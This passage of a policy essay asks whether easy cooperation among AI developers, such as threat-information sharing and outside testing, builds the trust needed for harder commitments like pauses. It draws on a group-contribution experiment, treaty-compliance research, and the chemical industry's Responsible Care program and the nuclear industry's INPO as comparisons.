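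The trial is useful only if it exposes cheats. A patient cheat would behave well until the full project began, and A would have learned nothing from the trial. If the stakes are suddenly much higher in the full project, a cheat has a good reason to wait.

*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment on gradually raising the contributions required of 64 groups of four people. In each round, every player chose whether to contribute a set amount, and the group succeeded only if all four did. Some groups faced a high amount from the start, some began with a low amount that later jumped to the high one, and some moved from low to high in steps. At the high amount, 61.1% of the groups that had moved up in steps succeeded, compared with 33.3% of those that had jumped and 16.7% of those that had started high.

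According to the researchers, players learn from each success what to expect of the others. Suppose a player gains as much when the group succeeds as she loses when she contributes and it fails. She should contribute only if there is at least a 50% chance that all three of the others will. If they decide independently, each must be about 79% likely to contribute (0.79³ ≈ 0.5). A few successes at low stakes can give her that confidence, and an early failure at high stakes can destroy it.

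The benefit faded as soon as players moved to new groups. If the same is true of companies, OpenAI and Anthropic's years of working together would do little to help either trust xAI or a Chinese developer.

Players in this experiment also gained nothing by free riding, because a player who held back while the other three contributed made the group fail. AI developers may face a different game. If their race is a prisoner's dilemma, which *Against racing to AGI* disputes, a developer does better by racing even if its rival holds back, and no series of small successes would change that.

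### What could carry over from one topic to another?

An easy agreement might produce several things, including trust in a rival's intentions. That trust is the hardest of them to build without much sacrifice, because a company reveals little about itself by doing something easy.

In the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a company should keep an agreement only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose company A starts out thinking its rival, B, is 50% likely to be reliable. A reliable company would certainly share reports about attackers, but an unreliable one would share them 95% of the time, because it gives up so little by doing so. When B shares a report, A should therefore raise its estimate only to about 51% (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.475)). A would need to see 14 independent acts of this kind to pass two-thirds. If B instead took a step that gave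 up more, which a reliable company would certainly take but an unreliable one would take only 30% of the time, that single step would raise A's estimate from 50% to 77%.

A working channel for sharing information can help even companies that distrust each other, because they can start the next project sooner if they already have approved contacts, a secure system and agreed definitions. But a channel for sharing network addresses doesn't let companies see their rivals' training runs.

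A company has less to gain from breaking a promise, whatever its intentions, if verification is good enough that it expects to be caught within days. Sharing threat reports does little to improve verification, since companies can't tell what the others have kept back. Outside testing helps more, because it trains evaluators who could later check harder promises.

These mechanisms should have different observable effects. If trust has grown, companies should ask for less inspection over time. Good communication channels should make later agreements quicker to reach but no more demanding. Better verification should lead companies to make stronger commitments in areas where inspectors already work.

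### Why a good record can mislead

By the early 1990s, several scholars had found that countries mostly keep their treaties, although other countries rarely punish them for breaches. Some concluded that most breaches come from vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or unforeseen changes. They argued that governments should therefore rely on advice, assistance and openness, and hardly at all on sanctions.

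In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that countries choose which treaties to sign, and mostly choose ones they can easily keep. They compare this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces, which would not show that rehearsals are useless.

They measure the depth of an agreement by how much it changes what the parties would have done without it. In their example, two countries each start with a tariff of 100%. If the countries agree to cut it by 5%, the threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs is enough to deter cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment must last longer. At an interest rate of 5%, even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

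Rivals that share threat reports could punish a company that cheats by cutting it off from future reports. The prospect of losing those reports may be enough to make a company contribute its share, but it would rarely outweigh months of extra sales from breaking a promise to delay a model. So even perfect compliance with the threat-information agreement would be weak evidence that the same companies would keep a promise to pause.

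Several treaties with good records required little. The second strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Countries made most of their cuts in the gases covered by the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, before they ratified it.

Trade agreements became deeper over several rounds of negotiation, but enforcement also became stronger, so starting small may not be the reason they deepened. Under the old system, a country could veto a ruling against itself, and members used sanctions only once. When they agreed to much larger reductions in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorizes retaliation almost automatically.

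The history of oil tankers shows how much the form of a rule can matter. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but inspectors could rarely see a discharge, and ships exceeded the limits many times over. A later convention required tankers to have separate ballast-water tanks, which inspectors could see in port. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

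Downs and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. At the end of the Cold War, the nuclear powers agreed to large cuts in missiles and warheads without strong enforcement, though the Soviet Union was by then a very different rival. They also accept that new technology or ideas can reduce the gain from cheating, so that deeper agreements need no extra punishment. In AI, this could happen if every developer came to believe that a careless company would be among the first victims of its own model, but Meta and Anthropic are far from agreeing on that.

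### When an easy agreement takes the place of a harder one

An easy agreement can also make a harder one less likely, by persuading people outside the industry that the problem is under control. Soon after American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* cited it as a prototype for a private system that could replace the government's nuclear regulator. The institute then had an annual budget of $11 million, and its later success depended partly on the regulator that the article proposed abolishing.

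A shared code can also make it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. After an accident, a careless company can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. If outsiders can't check its conduct, it benefits from the code's reputation without doing the work to follow it.

In *Changing Business as Usual*, the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill concluded that offshore oil companies would not reduce the risk of accidents enough without effective government oversight. But it also thought government oversight would not be enough on its own, and wanted chief executives to put pressure on their peers.

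The AI record is mixed on this point. Voluntary risk policies were an easy step for the companies, and they gave lawmakers something to build on. California now requires large developers to publish such policies and follow them. With SAFA, by contrast, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree among themselves before the government did more, so a private plan became a reason to postpone a government one. But the government's plan had already stalled, so SAFA did not displace it. Better evidence of displacement would be companies citing SAFA or the White House Accord in Congress as reasons to reject Amodei's proposed law.

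### Two industries that regulated themselves

Nash found that the environmental codes of American trade associations emerged in industries that the public and government considered untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control. The chemical and nuclear industries both fit that description by the 1980s, but their programs worked very differently.

#### Chemicals

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with a program called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The program had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets, graded its own progress and sent the result to the association.

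King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether members became cleaner, using government data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 were in the program in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. They used these comparisons to calculate how fast each company improved from year to year.

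Members improved no faster than other companies, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement disappeared when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that the program did no good is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, perhaps because they stood to gain more from the program's reputation.

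The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among companies outside the program, possibly because the program drew public attention to them. The study is limited because members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, and because the data don't cover accidents or worker safety.

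King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish each other. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), a study for an Australian research council, had already identified collective action problems in the program.

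Basta reports in the trade magazine Chemical Processing that Responsible Care later became stricter, with mandatory compliance and audits. This is some support for starting small, but disappointment seems to have driven the change more than trust did. By the late 1990s, industry leaders were saying publicly that they were disappointed with the program's performance, and the program was moving towards outside checks.

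#### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, American reactor operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, draws on more than a hundred interviews and credits INPO with a surprising success in self-regulation. The title comes from the head of an electricity company, who said each operator was a hostage of every other. One more accident could have closed the whole industry, because there are other ways to make electricity.

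INPO relies on peer review. Experienced plant staff inspect every site, and according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, inspections last five to six weeks and take place every 24 months. Once a year, INPO's president shows the chief executives of all the companies how each plant scored, from one (the best) to five. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote an executive who called this "management by embarrassment".

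INPO first circulated its full inspection reports throughout the industry, but this made chief executives nervous, so inspectors softened their criticism. It now gives each report only to the plant's owner and still sends the grades to every chief executive. SAFA could do the same. A developer would receive its auditor's detailed findings, and its competitors would learn only whether it had passed, which is most of what they need to decide whether to keep their own promises.

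Insurance gives operators another reason to care about each other's plants. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all operators help pay for a very large accident at any one plant. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that this makes them one another's insurers. He adds that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but that a plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without it. If he is right, expulsion from INPO would be a far heavier penalty than expulsion from the chemical program.

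The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that can close a plant, backs up INPO. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice given the agency its assessment of a plant, and in one case the agency ordered a shutdown.

INPO can also apply pressure of its own. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, its inspectors found managers unwilling to enforce standards, and a year later they again found serious problems. INPO sent a stern letter and met privately with the company's chief executive, but this did not solve the problems. It then formed a panel of people from the industry, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. Their successors carried out the reforms.

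INPO is only partly responsible for the industry's improvement. American reactors produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and about 91% by 2010. Taylor and Wolak also attribute this increase to mergers that put plants in the hands of fewer operators, and to pricing rules that rewarded reliable output. Regulated prices also limited what an operator could gain by taking risks. Taylor and Wolak worry that this protection is weakening, since an operator that sells electricity on an open market may be tempted to keep a plant running through a safety problem when prices are high.

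| | Chemical program, 1990s | Nuclear institute | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks** | Each company grades itself | Staff from across the industry | Auditors that each company chooses |
| **What rivals learn** | Little | Every plant's grade | Whatever the company publishes |
| **Penalty** | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, trouble with insurance, and a regulator that can close plants | Mostly damage to reputation, plus fines under some laws |
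| **Gain from cutting corners** | Lower costs | Small while the government set prices | Potentially very large |

AI developers are few, like nuclear operators, and an accident at one brings scrutiny to all of them. In most other ways, they look more like the chemical companies. Oil & Gas Journal warned that the nuclear model would be hard to copy in the oil industry because of antitrust law and trade secrets, and AI developers face both obstacles.

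The threat of closure is also weaker in AI. Taylor and Wolak write that banks had less reason than nuclear operators to police each other, because governments consider the financial sector essential and won't shut it down. American officials who believe they are in a race with China may well see AI the same way.

### What happened in AI from 2023 to 2026

#### Did developers reuse the same people and channels?

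Developers have reused the Frontier Model Forum's sharing channel, mostly for work close to its original purpose. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the channel has become important to the Forum's work on good practice and safety science. The Forum also plans to use it for tools too sensitive to publish, and to set up other secure links with governments. The existing channel also gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a place to compare notes on distillation. These examples are evidence that developers reuse existing channels, but much weaker evidence that agreement on easier topics builds trust.

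SAFA is harder to explain with this theory. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to plan a new body rather than try to give the Forum stronger powers. 李 describes SAFA as an attempt to create something with more power to act than the Forum. The reported candidates to lead or advise it include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. None of them appears to come from the Forum's staff. The companies' negotiators may have known each other from the Forum, but no public account establishes this.

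The best evidence of spillover between competitors is the binding testing agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026, after their informal tests of 2025. The talks began before the July break-in at Hugging Face, so that incident can't have caused them. The success of the 2025 tests is a natural explanation for why the two rivals considered more testing, but as far as outsiders know, they didn't sign the agreement.

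Anthropic's work with its evaluator METR is a clearer example. METR had tested Anthropic's monitoring system and criticized one of its risk reports before gaining employee-level access in October 2026. Anthropic also starts newer evaluators on stricter terms, much as Watson's model would suggest. But METR sells no rival product, so Anthropic had less to fear from it than from OpenAI.

#### Does membership of the Forum predict support for SAFA?

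All three of SAFA's planners belong to the Forum, but that proves very little, because six of the seven main American developers are members (xAI is the exception). Three developers picked at random from the seven would all be members 57% of the time (20 of the 35 possible choices).

Membership in the Forum has not produced agreement. Meta joined in 2024 and still opposes industry-wide coordination, and Amazon and Microsoft do not appear to have joined the plan. The White House Accord does not fit the theory either, since xAI signed it without being a Forum member, while Amazon and Microsoft, which are members, did not sign.

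Three of the Forum's four founders are planning SAFA, and neither of the later members is. A longer history together might explain this, but so could the three companies' lead in AI. They have the most capable models to worry about, and they would probably write most of the rules. Both could be reasons for founding the Forum as well as for wanting SAFA.

Downs and colleagues suggest another explanation for the split, which is that demanding agreements may have few members because including everyone limits the terms to what the least willing will accept. A body with three founders could therefore ask more of them than the Forum asks of its six members, though its rules would not bind the developers that stayed out.

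#### Did commitments deepen as they became more costly?

Agreement deepened most clearly on outside checks. In 2023 the companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models. The 2026 Accord requires an independent auditor by a fixed date, and Anthropic has gone well beyond that with METR. Information sharing also became more definite, moving from a general promise in 2023 to a signed agreement in 2025, but it still requires developers to give up very little.

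The strongest joint promise to halt dates from Seoul in 2024, and Anthropic has since weakened its own. If cooperation had steadily built trust, two more years of working together should have made these promises firmer.

Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some of their work in 2026, which meant giving up more than most of their earlier commitments had required. But each company decided alone and did not ask rivals to promise the same, so the delays show that both became more willing to act on safety but do not show that they trusted their rivals more.

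### Explanations other than trust

Several things changed between 2023 and 2026 that could have produced the same agreements. The table sets spillover beside its main competitors.

| Explanation | Fits well | Fits badly | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spillover** | Reuse of the Forum's channel; the testing talks of 2026 | Weaker promises to halt; Meta's opposition to SAFA | Companies with a history of cooperation accept harder terms than similar companies without one |
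| **Incidents** | The Accord, two months after the Hugging Face break-in | The model tests of 2025 | Commitments come soon after accidents and weaken in quiet years |
| **Faster progress** | The new interest in pacing | The lack of a joint limit | Commitments follow jumps in capability, even without an accident |
| **Government pressure** | The Accord, which outsiders to the Forum also signed | Delays that President Trump did not want | Companies drop commitments when officials lose interest |
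| **Commercial interest** | Sharing on distillation | Anthropic's training delay | Companies cooperate only where it protects sales |

In other industries, incidents have often led competitors to cooperate on safety. Nuclear operators founded INPO nine months after Three Mile Island, without years of smaller agreements beforehand. Chemical companies took almost five years to act after Bhopal, by which time their public standing had fallen far. In AI, the break-in at Hugging Face came shortly before the Accord and the latest plans for SAFA.

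Government pressure explains the Accord's membership better than trust does. Nvidia and xAI had no history in the Forum, but they signed the same text as Anthropic and OpenAI in front of the president. However, the effect of government pressure is hard to separate from that of the incident, because officials became more interested after it.

Faster progress in model capabilities could give developers a stronger reason to want limits, but it could also increase what a company can gain by ignoring them. This would explain why the same companies spoke more favorably about pacing in 2026 while weakening some of their promises to halt.

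These explanations can also work together. An accident may make companies want an agreement, and an existing channel may then determine how quickly they can reach one. If so, the Forum has been useful preparation even if it has not made anyone more willing to agree.

The Forum's plan to share threat information with companies outside it may provide a useful test. If xAI joined the exchange, researchers could check whether its conduct changed more than that of developers whose status stayed the same. They would need to look at harder commitments, such as publishing audit results or accepting SAFA's rules. A single company would be weak evidence, especially if it joined because it had already decided to be more cooperative. King and Lenox compared thousands of plants and still could not rule out hidden differences between members and non-members.

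The terms of future agreements would also help show why cooperation had deepened. A second testing agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic that covered unreleased models with fewer safeguards would suggest that trust had grown. If the same agreement relied on a neutral laboratory and heavy penalties, better verification would be the more likely reason. A year without a serious incident or new pressure from Washington would also help, because neither could explain any deeper cooperation that year.

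The most direct evidence would be the companies' own records of who proposed each agreement, which earlier contacts they used and why some talks failed. The antitrust lawsuit of September 2026 could make those records public.
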